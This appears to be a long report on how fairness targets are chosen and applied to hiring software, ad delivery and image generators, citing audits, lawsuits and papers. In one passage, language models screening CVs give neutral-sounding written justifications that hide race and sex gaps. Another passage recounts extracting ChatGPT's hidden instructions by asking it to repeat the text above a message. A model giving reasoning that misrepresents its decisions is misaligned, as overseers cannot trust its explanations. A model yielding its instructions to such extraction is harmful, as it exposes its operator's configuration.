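Each assumption requires its own method. If measured differences are real, software should give similar results to people with similar scores. (A yes-or-no decision can't do this perfectly, because someone just above the cut-off gets the interview and someone just below it does not.) If the groups are really equal, the software should equalise results between them. Suppose that men average 70 on a test and women 60, but that the true difference in skill is 4 points. Ranking by score carries all 10 points into the decision, including 6 that come from a faulty test. Equalising the groups removes all 10, including the 4 that were real, so some men lose out to less skilled women. Friedler and colleagues show, using a more general version of this case, that neither method is safe if the other's assumption is true.

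*On the (im)possibility of fairness* leaves designers to choose an assumption based on their beliefs about the task. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, used the same two assumptions to classify methods for ordering lists of candidates. The earlier paper, by Friedler and colleagues, also draws on the economist John Roemer, who traced many disagreements about opportunity to when the playing field should be leveled and from what age people should be held responsible for their choices. In the surgeon example, someone who would level the field at birth will want about 51 women in 100, while someone who treats every choice after medical school as the doctor's own may accept 34%, women's share of applications.

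Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) draws a related distinction between bias-preserving and bias-transforming fairness metrics. It calls a metric bias-preserving if a tool that perfectly reproduced the past decisions in its data would always pass it. Suppose an employer interviewed 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 equally qualified women. A tool that predicts these decisions perfectly has an error rate of zero for both sexes, so it passes a test that requires equal error rates. It fails a test that requires equal selection rates, which is bias-transforming because passing it may mean departing from past decisions.

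Wachter and colleagues open with an example from 2020, when the pandemic stopped England's A-levels, the exams that decide university places, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict grades. The algorithm fitted grades to each school's earlier results, which limited what a strong student at a historically weak school could get. Poorer and ethnic minority students lost grades disproportionately. The algorithm reproduced past results, as it was designed to. After a public outcry, officials raised grades towards teachers' predictions, but this did not address why some schools had done worse for years.

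Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about individuals because, they argue, EU law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to stop new discrimination. Their distinction could be extended to reference distributions: the training data and the current workforce preserve existing inequality, while equal shares can transform it. The qualified pool preserves the effects of whatever happened before people qualified. But a willingness to depart from the past doesn't show that the new distribution is just, and lawyers have not settled that question for developers. Weerts (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, concludes that moral assumptions often remain implicit in both the reasoning of the EU's highest court and computer scientists' metrics.

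### A world without past injustice

If a corrective skew is meant to counteract past injustice, the obvious reference is the distribution that would exist without that injustice. Friedler and colleagues give a version of this idea in which a college that wants to act as a social equaliser might judge applicants by the abilities they would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. For surgeons, the corresponding question is how many would be women if nobody had ever kept women out or discouraged them.

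Nobody knows what share of surgeons would be women without historical injustice. If women entered surgery at the same rate as men from today's medical schools, they would eventually make up about 60% of surgeons. But women are 60.8% of British paediatricians, and if some of them prefer paediatrics, the just share in surgery could be lower. Injustice also affects those preferences. RCS England lists women's early impressions of surgical culture and the difficulty of combining the job with family life among the barriers. In the GMC's 2024 survey of doctors in training, 9% of the women who answered questions about discriminatory behaviour reported unwelcome sexual comments or advances, compared with 4% of the men. These figures are good evidence that something keeps women away, but there is no accepted way to use them to calculate how many more women would otherwise have become surgeons.

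The calculation gets harder the further back the injustice goes. Many British doctors come from countries that Britain once ruled. Without the empire, different patterns of migration would have given the UK a different population, so it is unclear even which people to count.

Some philosophers think that more information wouldn't solve the problem. Kusner and colleagues proposed in "Counterfactual Fairness" (2017) that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. To test a decision about a woman applying for surgical training, one imagines her as a man, works out what else in her file would have changed as a result, and compares the decisions. In "What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?" (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that being a woman in a given society partly consists in how others treat you and what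 they expect of you, so sex is not a separate cause of those things. If so, one can't change a person's sex and leave the rest of the social world as it was.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart similarly argue in "The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning" (2021) that social categories such as race may not allow this kind of imagined change at all. Anyone who relies on such a change should at least explain what they take the category to be and which imagined world they have in mind.

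These arguments count heavily against asking whether a particular applicant would have succeeded as a man. They have less force against removing a specific barrier, because that changes nobody's sex. For example, the NHS has limited doctors to five applications each from 2026. If men had been sending more applications than women, the women's share should rise, and RCS England will be able to see by how much. Such an experiment measures the effect of one obstacle in the existing world, so even many of them could not establish a just share of women surgeons. They can, however, support a judgment about whether the current share is too low. If barriers have kept women out of surgery, 16.9% is too low, and a developer can say so without knowing whether the right figure is 45% or 60%. Choosing a target requires another justification, such as the simplicity of equal shares.

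### Who may choose

The remaining candidate is a distribution chosen by the user. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that a system should state its target openly and let others check whether its outputs meet it. In their design, the user can ask for equal shares, official statistics or some other distribution, and they make no claim about which is correct. If a user declares a target of 40 women in 100, then 35 is five too few, regardless of the actual share of women in the profession. This approach assumes that users are entitled to decide, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that it doesn't prevent someone from declaring a biased target. It also needs a default. When their system finds no reliable statistics, it aims for equal shares of six skin types unless the user specifies something else.

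A user generating a private picture has a strong claim to choose the reference distribution, because the user knows what the picture is for. That claim weakens when other people bear the consequences. An employer who sets the target for a hiring tool is also a user, but the applicants never agreed to the employer's idea of fairness. The employer knows what the job requires, so it can define the qualified pool better than most outsiders, but it also has an interest in defining the pool so that its past decisions look reasonable.

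Developers set the default, but controlling the system doesn't give them special insight into how many surgeons ought to be women. The people depicted have a better claim to a say, since a bad depiction harms them. However, it is hard to find out what they want or who may speak for them.

The available surveys help only a little. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) asked people to rank Stable Diffusion images and analyzed whether they felt represented. Of the 133 usable responses, 48 came from North America (34 of them from Mexico), 39 from Europe, 20 from Africa, 18 from Oceania and only 8 from Asia, where most of the world's people live. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) worked with three disability communities in richer and poorer countries. For each community, the researchers built a model that scores images by how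 its members want to appear. These scores matched the members' own ratings significantly better than widely used measures of image quality did.

Neither study supports a particular number, because both examine whether people recognise themselves in the pictures or like how they appear, not what share of the pictures their group should have. They do suggest that a developer could meet a numerical target and still disappoint the people it meant to include, for example by showing more wheelchair users but making all of them look helpless. Relying on ratings from viewers in general raises a different problem. In their study of image search, Kay and colleagues found that people rated results more highly when the results matched the stereotype of an occupation, so a developer who followed only such ratings would have a reason to leave stereotypes uncorrected.

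A legislature can overrule all of these parties and has to answer to voters. It has the best claim to choose the reference distribution when a system distributes jobs, because the people who lose out deserve a rule that neither the employer nor a software company wrote for its own convenience. South Africa's government already sets numerical targets for employers under a statute. A legislature's claim is weaker for generated images. A law that fixed the share of women in images of surgeons would let the government decide how people may depict the world, and a generator that serves a hundred countries could face a hundred such laws.

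## Correcting a hiring tool

A hypothetical engineering firm advertises a job and receives 300 applications, 200 from men and 100 from women. The job requires a degree and a licence, which 150 of the men and 60 of the women have. Screening software scores those 210 people, and the firm interviews the 60 with the highest scores, 45 men and 15 women. Any employer who suspects that its software is skewed has to start with numbers like these.

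### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members in the pool whom the employer selects. The firm interviewed 30% of the qualified men (45 of 150) and 25% of the qualified women (15 of 60). US employers often compare such rates using the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence that a procedure disadvantages the group. The women's rate is 83% of the men's (25 ÷ 30), so the software passes.

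If the pool is everyone who applied, the rates are 22.5% for men and 15% for women. The ratio is 15 ÷ 22.5 = 0.67, well below the 0.80 needed to pass. The job requirements explain the difference. Of the men who applied, 75% had the degree and licence, compared with 60% of the women, a ratio of 0.80, which only just passes. The ratios from successive stages multiply (0.80 × 0.83 = 0.67), so a process can fail as a whole even when each stage passes. A firm that audited only its software would find nothing to correct and might never ask whether the job needs the licence.

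The rule also doesn't account for chance. Even if the process treated both sexes alike, luck would produce a gap as large as 22.5% against 15% about one time in eight. Giving three of the men's interviews to women would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.86. Conversely, at a very large employer with 21,000 qualified applicants instead of 210, a gap between 30% and 25% would pass even though it could not plausibly be luck. An employer should therefore also test for statistical significance.

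The federal government is moving away from the Guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that act in employment, planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported a projected date of November 2026 for the final rule. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) still advised employers to keep monitoring, because liability for disparate impact does not depend on the Guidelines. Even without the Guidelines, the calculation is useful to a firm that wants to know what it is correcting.

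### Widening the pool

The firm could try to attract more women. Suppose it finds another 100 female applicants, as well qualified as the first, and still holds 60 interviews. If the software selects among them as it did before, women get 24 of the 60 interviews instead of 15. Their share rises from 25% to 40%, but the ratio of selection rates is still 0.67, because outreach doesn't change how the software selects applicants.

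If only 40 of the new applicants have the degree and licence, the four-fifths ratio falls to 0.56, even though more women get interviews than before. An employer who watches only that ratio could mistake successful outreach for discrimination. Outreach costs money and takes time, but the firm applies the same standard to everyone. Men face more competition, but none loses an interview because of a rule about sex.

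### Who sees the advert

Much outreach now happens on online platforms, where the advertiser chooses who may see an advert and the platform's software selects which of those people are shown it. In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking complained to the EEOC that Facebook's software steered job adverts towards particular ages and sexes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Job Ads Illegally Discriminate, Female Truckers Say* (2022). Earlier that year Facebook's owner, Meta, had settled a federal lawsuit alleging similar steering of housing adverts by race, sex and other characteristics. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum. The settlement also required Meta to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

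The system's reference distribution is the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one advert of any kind in the past 30 days. Users who see more adverts count for more. The system compares each group's share of this audience with its share of the times the advert appears:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

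If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the views, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percentage points. That is the share of views that would have to move from men to women to remove the gap.

Adverts compete in an automatic auction each time a user could see one. When a gap appears, Meta's system raises the advertiser's bid for users who would probably narrow it and lowers the bid for others. Writing for Meta, Austin (2023) explained in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the company estimates race from surnames, locations and census statistics. The part of the system that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's sex or race. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly.

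The settlement allowed some variance. The Justice Department announced that by the end of 2023 the variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. In October 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the system to job adverts in the US.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical adverts. They switched the correction on for one advert in each pair by labelling it as a housing advert, although the adverts were for things like golf, a hair product and university courses. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% for every uncorrected advert. The correction brought it below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 uncorrected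 adverts, so there was less to correct.

On average, the corrected adverts reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching a given number of people cost 12.02% more. The system narrowed the gap partly by showing the advert less to both groups, as happened in four of the six pairs compared for the hair product. Imana and colleagues tried splitting the advertiser's budget instead, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The added expense therefore comes from Meta's design and is not inevitable.

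Another weakness of the settlement's measure is that it counts views rather than people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero, even though only one woman has seen it.

The system had much less effect on an advert labelled as a job than on the same advert labelled as housing. When Imana and colleagues gave a hair-product advert a housing label, 43–44% of its audience was Black, close to their estimate of the Black share of eligible users. With an employment or credit label the figure was 55–60%, and with no label it was 60–65%. They tested only one advert, with three audiences per label, so the result can't establish how well the system works for job adverts in general, but it gives no reason to assume that the voluntary version works as well as the compulsory one.

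Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026 and never covered job adverts. Meta's current rules for advertisers, *Special Ad Categories* (2026), still prevent employers from choosing an audience by sex or postcode, and generally by age. But those rules limit what the advertiser selects, and the skew at issue arises later, when Meta delivers the adverts. The settlement obliged Meta to correct delivery only for housing adverts, so whether it does the same for job adverts, and how strictly, is largely up to the company.

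### Changing the data or the model

The engineering firm's software learned from past hiring decisions and may have picked up their biases. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024), a survey, mentions a CV-ranking tool at Amazon as a known case. One remedy is to reweight the records before training. Kamiran and Calders described a standard way to do this in "Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination" (2012). Each record gets the weight

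weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) ÷ share of records with both.

Suppose the firm hired 28 of the 70 men in its old files and 6 of the 30 women, or 34 of 100 people overall. Each hired woman gets a weight of 0.30 × 0.34 ÷ 0.06 = 1.7, and each hired man gets 0.85. Rejected women get 0.825 and rejected men get 1.1. In the weighted records, 34% of men and 34% of women were hired, so the software no longer learns to associate being a man with being hired.

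Reweighting works better than adding more women's files with the same biased outcomes, but it has drawbacks. Six women now count as about ten, so anything peculiar to them has an exaggerated influence. If the firm's managers hired only women who resembled the men already there, the software will keep preferring such women. Reweighting also assumes that the two groups should have succeeded at equal rates, which the firm cannot confirm from its files. Because reweighting changes only the training, the firm still has to check who gets interviews.

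The firm could instead train many versions of the software and choose among them. Versions with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes, so one might put 15 women among the top 60 and another 19 while predicting past decisions equally well. Choosing the second seems to have little downside, since the firm loses no measured accuracy and applies one standard to all applicants. However, if the firm tries fifty versions and picks the one that selects the most women, some of that version's advantage will be luck and may disappear with the next batch of applicants. The firm should therefore test its choice on files it didn't use to make that choice. Accuracy here also measures only how well a version predicts the old decisions, in which managers may have underrated women.

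### Re-ranking a list of ten

Re-ranking reorders a hiring tool's results without changing the software. The best-documented case comes from LinkedIn, whose Recruiter product lets employers search for candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) described a method that makes the results of each search match a target at every point down the list, because recruiters pay most attention to the top.

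For a group with target share p, the first k places must contain at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. The method fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the method gives the next place to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it gives the place to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group below its maximum. With a target of 40% women, the list must include at least one woman in the first three places, two in the first five, three in the first eight and four in the first ten.

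In the invented example below, the candidates ranked eleventh and twelfth by score are a man with 73 points and a woman with 70.

| Place | Ranked by score | Minimum number of women so far | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 95 | 0 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | Man, 93 | 0 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | Man, 91 | 1 | Woman, 88 |
| 4 | Woman, 88 | 1 | Man, 91 |
| 5 | Man, 87 | 2 | Woman, 80 |
| 6 | Man, 85 | 2 | Man, 87 |
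| 7 | Man, 84 | 2 | Man, 85 |
| 8 | Woman, 80 | 3 | Woman, 74 |
| 9 | Man, 79 | 3 | Man, 84 |
| 10 | Woman, 74 | 4 | Woman, 70 |

The first two places go to the men with 95 and 93 points. The third must go to a woman, so the woman with 88 moves ahead of the man with 91, who takes fourth place. The same thing happens at the fifth, eighth and tenth places. The average score of the ten drops only from 85.6 to 84.7, but the whole loss falls on one man with 79 points, whose place on the list goes to a woman with 70.

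The rule would also move men up if the software had ranked too many women at the top, because men have a minimum too (six of the ten). With many groups, the rule can miss a minimum, because several groups can need the same place and only one candidate can fill it. Geyik and colleagues proved that this can't happen with up to three groups but can with four or more, and they offered a slower method for those cases that always meets the minimums.

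The target for women in each search was based on the qualified pool, meaning everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. Criteria that excluded most women therefore also lowered the target.

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave re-ranked results to a random half of several hundred thousand Recruiter users. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In a typical uncorrected search, the less well represented sex had about 77% of its target share among the first 100 candidates, compared with about 99% after re-ranking. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. Both counts were totals, so they don't show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women. After the test, LinkedIn introduced the method for all Recruiter users worldwide.

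The test is now eight years old. In "Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn" (2023), Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues at the company described a broader framework that separates equal treatment by the AI from what people may fairly expect of the product as a whole. In this framework, representative search results are mainly a matter of product expectations, so the 2018 figures are a poor guide to how LinkedIn ranks candidates today.

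### Separate cut-offs

The engineering firm could also set a different passing score for each sex, say 80 for men and 76 for women. This gives it the most direct control over selection rates, because it can lower one cut-off until they match. To fill 60 interviews at equal rates, it would invite 20 women if it calculates the rates among all applicants, and about 17 if it counts only qualified ones.

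Separate cut-offs are easiest to defend if the firm has evidence that its scores understate women's ability by about four points. To apply them, the firm needs to know each applicant's sex, and a man with 79 points can see which rule kept him from getting an interview. Re-ranking often selects the same people, but separate cut-offs make the different treatment explicit, which matters when a lawyer examines the tool.

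### Language models that read CVs

Many employers now use language models to read CVs. Researchers test these models with a method from studies of human employers. They send out pairs of applications that are identical except for the names, which are typical of different sexes or races. Any consistent difference in the response must then come from the name.

"Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval" (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an early and widely cited audit, found a strong preference for white men. It tested three models that turn texts into lists of numbers to measure how closely a CV matches a job description. Across more than 500 CVs and a similar number of job descriptions, the models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%.

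Audits of the best-known chat models have mostly found that they favour women, with mixed results by race. In "Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions" (2024), Gaebler and colleagues had models rate applications for teaching jobs while varying the applicant's apparent race and sex. The differences were moderate and tended to favour women and ethnic minorities. In "Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models" (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. Women got higher scores than comparable men, but Black men got lower ones, a disadvantage that an audit of sex alone would miss. The effects were small, at 1–2% according to one later summary.

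In "Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions" (2025), David Rozado had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for each of 70 professions. He then swapped the names and had the models choose again. They chose the CV with the woman's name about 57% of the time.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest comparison across model generations, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and asked them whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and favoured men by 1.92 points. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white applicants. None of the 13 later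 models significantly favoured white or male applicants. Nine of them favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and ten of the 12 tested for a sex gap favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

### Why the audits disagree

Part of the explanation is how companies train the models. A model that only measures the similarity of texts inherits the associations in those texts, whereas developers train chat models further to give answers that people approve of, often including ones that avoid prejudice. Gao and colleagues suspect that this later training first pushed the preference past zero, then brought it back as the training improved. That fits their results, but they didn't experiment with the training, and their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model.

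The result also depends on the task, even with the same model. In Rozado's audit, a model had to pick one of two people, so even a very slight preference could decide the choice. Gao and colleagues let the model accept or reject both, and GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in only 5.8% of the pairs that tested race. Preferences of similar strength could therefore produce a 57 to 43 split in a forced choice and a two-point gap in separate decisions.

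Details in the prompt can also create a gap between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, even though the prompt still told models not to discriminate. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a manager who read it would not have noticed the gap. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models could infer race from membership of a historically Black college's alumni network.

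Job adverts can shift scores in the other direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of adverts for six models that anyone can download. Wording that stressed stereotypically masculine qualities lowered female candidates' scores, and more cooperative wording partly undid this. Wording with coded signals of exclusion lowered non-white candidates' scores by more. The models received an explicit label for each candidate's sex or race, and the effect depended mainly on that label, so it may be weaker when a model has to infer sex or race from a name.

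Results also vary with the CV. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to identical ones without. One model rated a well-qualified human resources candidate higher when the CV had a female name, while another rated an underqualified candidate lower when the CV had a name, whether male or female. An audit can therefore establish only what a particular model does with particular prompts, adverts and CVs, not whether "AI" in general favours men or women in hiring.

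### Measuring before correcting

An employer who has read only the 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan might add a bonus to women's scores to cancel the expected bias against them. Suppose its model already favors women, selecting 32% of them and 26% of men for interviews. The men's rate is 81% of the women's, which just passes the four-fifths rule. The bonus would widen this gap. If it raises the women's rate to 36% and leaves the men's unchanged, the ratio falls to 72% and the tool fails the rule, with men as the disadvantaged group. If the number of interviews is fixed, the men's rate would drop too, and the ratio would fall further.

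Re-ranking like LinkedIn's is less prone to this mistake, because it compares the actual list with the target and can move either sex up. A fixed bonus, or an instruction to "favour diverse candidates", pushes in the same direction whatever the model's existing bias. Before using either, an employer should run paired CVs through the complete system, with its own job adverts and prompts, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

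Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and sex inside the model. While a language model reads a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They compared the activations for male and female candidates, and for Black and white ones, to find the direction in which each pair differed. They then moved every new candidate to the midpoint along that direction:

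v′ = v + (b − v·u)u,

where v is the list of activations, u the direction (with length 1), v·u the candidate's position along it and b the midpoint. A candidate on the female side and one on the male side end up at the same point, so the edit can cancel a preference without anybody knowing which way it ran. The gaps usually shrank to below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. General performance dropped by less than 0.5% on two of the open models and by 1–3.7% on versions of a third.

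Editing the model's activations removes a difference in treatment but doesn't favor any group to make up for past injustice. If past exclusion has left women with fewer years of experience, the edited model will still count that against them. The employer also needs access to the activations, which suppliers of closed commercial models normally don't give.

### Do recruiters follow the recommendation?

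In most firms a person makes the final choice, so a correction to a hiring tool matters only if it affects that choice. In "No Thoughts Just AI" (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured either group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. If real recruiters behave this way, human review will remove neither a harmful skew nor a corrective one.

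The participants had no company to answer to and no colleagues to work with afterwards, so they may have deferred more than a recruiter would. But *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who expressed scepticism about AI could default to its advice when its recommendations were inconsistent.

People follow a reordered list less reliably than an explicit recommendation. In "What You See Is What You Get?" (2019), Peng and colleagues showed participants lists of candidates with different proportions of men and women. Balanced lists evened out the choices in some professions, but in others participants kept preferring one sex. In "Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?" (2021), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju simulated hiring on the freelance site TaskRabbit using several ranking methods, including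 the one LinkedIn used. Re-ranking generally raised the selection rates of under-represented candidates, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

Recruiters can also ignore the software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a recruitment platform where recruiters decide for each job whether to look at the AI's suggestions, often based on how hard the job seems to fill. They can also add candidates from their own searches. Correcting the AI's list has no effect on jobs where nobody opens it, so employers need to calculate selection rates separately for the software's list and for the people recruiters invite.

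## Correcting an image generator

An image generator has no list of candidates to reorder, so to show women in 40 of every 100 pictures of an engineer, a developer has to change how often the system draws a woman when the user hasn't said whom to draw, while leaving other requests unchanged. OpenAI announced such a correction in 2022. Google's version failed so publicly in 2024 that the company stopped its chatbot from drawing people for six months.

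### Four places to intervene

A generator turns the user's words into embeddings, which then steer the removal of noise. Smith and colleagues sort correction methods by whether they act on the words, the embeddings, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the removal of noise.

Prompt rewriting acts on the words. Software checks whether a request leaves the person's sex open and, if so, adds it before the text reaches the model. Suppose the model draws 10 women in 100 for "an engineer" and always obeys the word "female". If the software adds that word to a share q of the requests and leaves the rest alone, the share of women is

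q + (1 − q) × 0.10,

so the developer reaches 40% by adding it to a third of them. This depends on the model's own tendency, however. If a new version draws 30 women by default, the same rule produces 53. It is safer to specify the sex every time, with "female" in 40% of requests and "male" in 60%. Rewriting is cheap and requires no access to the weights, but Smith and colleagues regard it as a superficial patch because the model's associations stay as they were.

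It also works only as well as the model follows instructions. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) tested OpenAI's early generator DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. When prompts stated a sex, 5% of DALL-E 2's pictures showed the other sex, and a request for a "black mail carrier" produced white people. Picture quality also tended to be lower when the prompt asked for the sex the model rarely drew in that occupation.

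Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model a little further. In a method that Shen and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model draws a batch of engineers, a classifier labels them, and the software compares the batch with the target. Roughly speaking, if a batch of ten contains one woman and the target is four, training pushes the three pictures of men that need the least change towards pictures of women. To save computing, developers usually leave each large table of weights W as it is and learn a small correction to it:

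W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are thin tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a thickness of four, they learn 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Afterwards nobody has to touch the prompt. But the classifier's mistakes become part of the training, and the new tendency can spill over into requests where the developer didn't want it.

A developer can edit the embeddings, where the numbers for "engineer" are often closer to those for "man" than to those for "woman". The kind of calculation that Karvonen and Marks used inside language models that read CVs can remove this difference. In an image generator, this gives the developer little control over the final share of women, because the part that draws the picture has its own associations and may still draw a man for a neutral "engineer". A developer with a target can instead learn one correction that leads to women and another that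 leads to men, and add each to the embedding as often as the target requires.

Guidance during generation uses a classifier to steer the picture as it forms. At each step, the classifier estimates whether the half-finished image will show a man or a woman, and the software shifts the image slightly towards the desired answer. A target such as 40% women applies to a set of pictures, so the software has to pick the sex for each picture in advance or steer a whole batch at once. The extra calculation at every step makes generation slower. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes a working example with a different purpose. When a classifier flagged a picture as racy, the system generated it again and steered away from such content.

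None of these methods distinguishes a request for "an engineer" from a request for the staff of a particular firm in 1950, so a developer has to add a separate rule for that. The methods are also hard to compare. Smith and colleagues found no standard test for them, and the code for some important ones is unavailable. They want tests to cover image quality, how closely images follow the prompt, unfamiliar subjects and side effects, as well as the reduction in bias.

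### From the world's population to equal shares

OpenAI's first adjustment repaired a skew that the company had introduced. Before training DALL-E 2, OpenAI filtered out sexual and violent images, and women appear disproportionately in the sexual ones. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew fewer women than models trained on the original data, so the company compensated for the filter. This moved the outputs back towards the original data, so it wasn't a corrective skew in the strict sense.

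In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without giving race or sex. The technique was meant to make pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately, so OpenAI had at least named its reference distribution. OpenAI said the technique worked "at the system level" but did not explain how. Users soon suspected that the company was changing their prompts. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a user who complained that month that a character's ethnicity changed from one storyboard picture to the next.

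OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the correction. That could be a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, so the figure doesn't show how varied the pictures became or how closely they matched the makeup of the world's population.

Outsiders mostly compared generators' images with the US workforce. In Naik and Nushi's audit, DALL-E 2 came close to the official share of women in eight of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion in seven. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers, and it drew no Black workers in 72% of occupations. A Bloomberg analysis from the same year, summarised in Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, found that 7% of the doctors Stable Diffusion drew were women, compared with 39% of doctors in the US.

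These errors were large, but the count of eight in 43 doesn't measure stereotyping alone. Stable Diffusion also drew too many women as pilots and police officers. A generator deliberately built to show equal numbers of men and women in every occupation would fail the same test wherever the real workforce is lopsided.

In October 2023, OpenAI used ChatGPT to make the correction for DALL-E 3. ChatGPT expanded each user's request into a more detailed prompt for the image model. The people pictured in an early trial had been mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT's instructions to produce more varied descriptions. Early versions rewrote requests too heavily, sometimes adding people to a scene or giving human characteristics to nonhuman things.

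OpenAI also released a weaker correction than it could have. It scored several set-ups by how well they achieved the behaviour it wanted, though the scores are meaningful only for comparing the set-ups with each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step by another language model raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

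In December 2023, the philosopher Derek Leben obtained the wording of those instructions by asking ChatGPT to repeat all the words above his message. He and Vincent Conitzer discussed the reply in *How ChatGPT Has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (2024). The instructions required ChatGPT to state the descent and gender of each person in a picture and to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability". In 17 months, OpenAI had apparently changed its baseline from the world's population to equal shares for each descent.

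The rule listed Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White as examples of descent. If ChatGPT had applied that list literally, each label would have come up one time in six. Since "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing in the US, a third of the people would have been white, and none would have been East Asian. The rule also required choices "grounded in reality", but equal shares of every descent would be unrealistic for most occupations or places.

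By January 2024 the rule had disappeared from the instructions, and Conitzer and Leben could find no explanation from OpenAI. They use pictures of US doctors as an example. Equal shares for the five racial groups in the US census would make 20% of the doctors Black, while matching the population would give 14% and matching the profession 6%. They prefer the lower two figures but accept that someone could argue for a higher share to compensate for past unfairness.

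Users' complaints from this period show how equal shares worked in practice. *DALL-E 3: Opinionated, Boring*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a request for a Renaissance painting of a crowd, which ChatGPT rewrote to include one person of Asian descent, one of African descent and so on. Popular AI describes a case from January 2024 in which a developer asked for a child named Kate cooking with friends, and the rewritten prompt gave the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities. These complaints show that the rule could affect requests where the user had a setting in mind but hadn't mentioned anyone's race, though they can't establish how often this happened.

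### Gemini in February 2024

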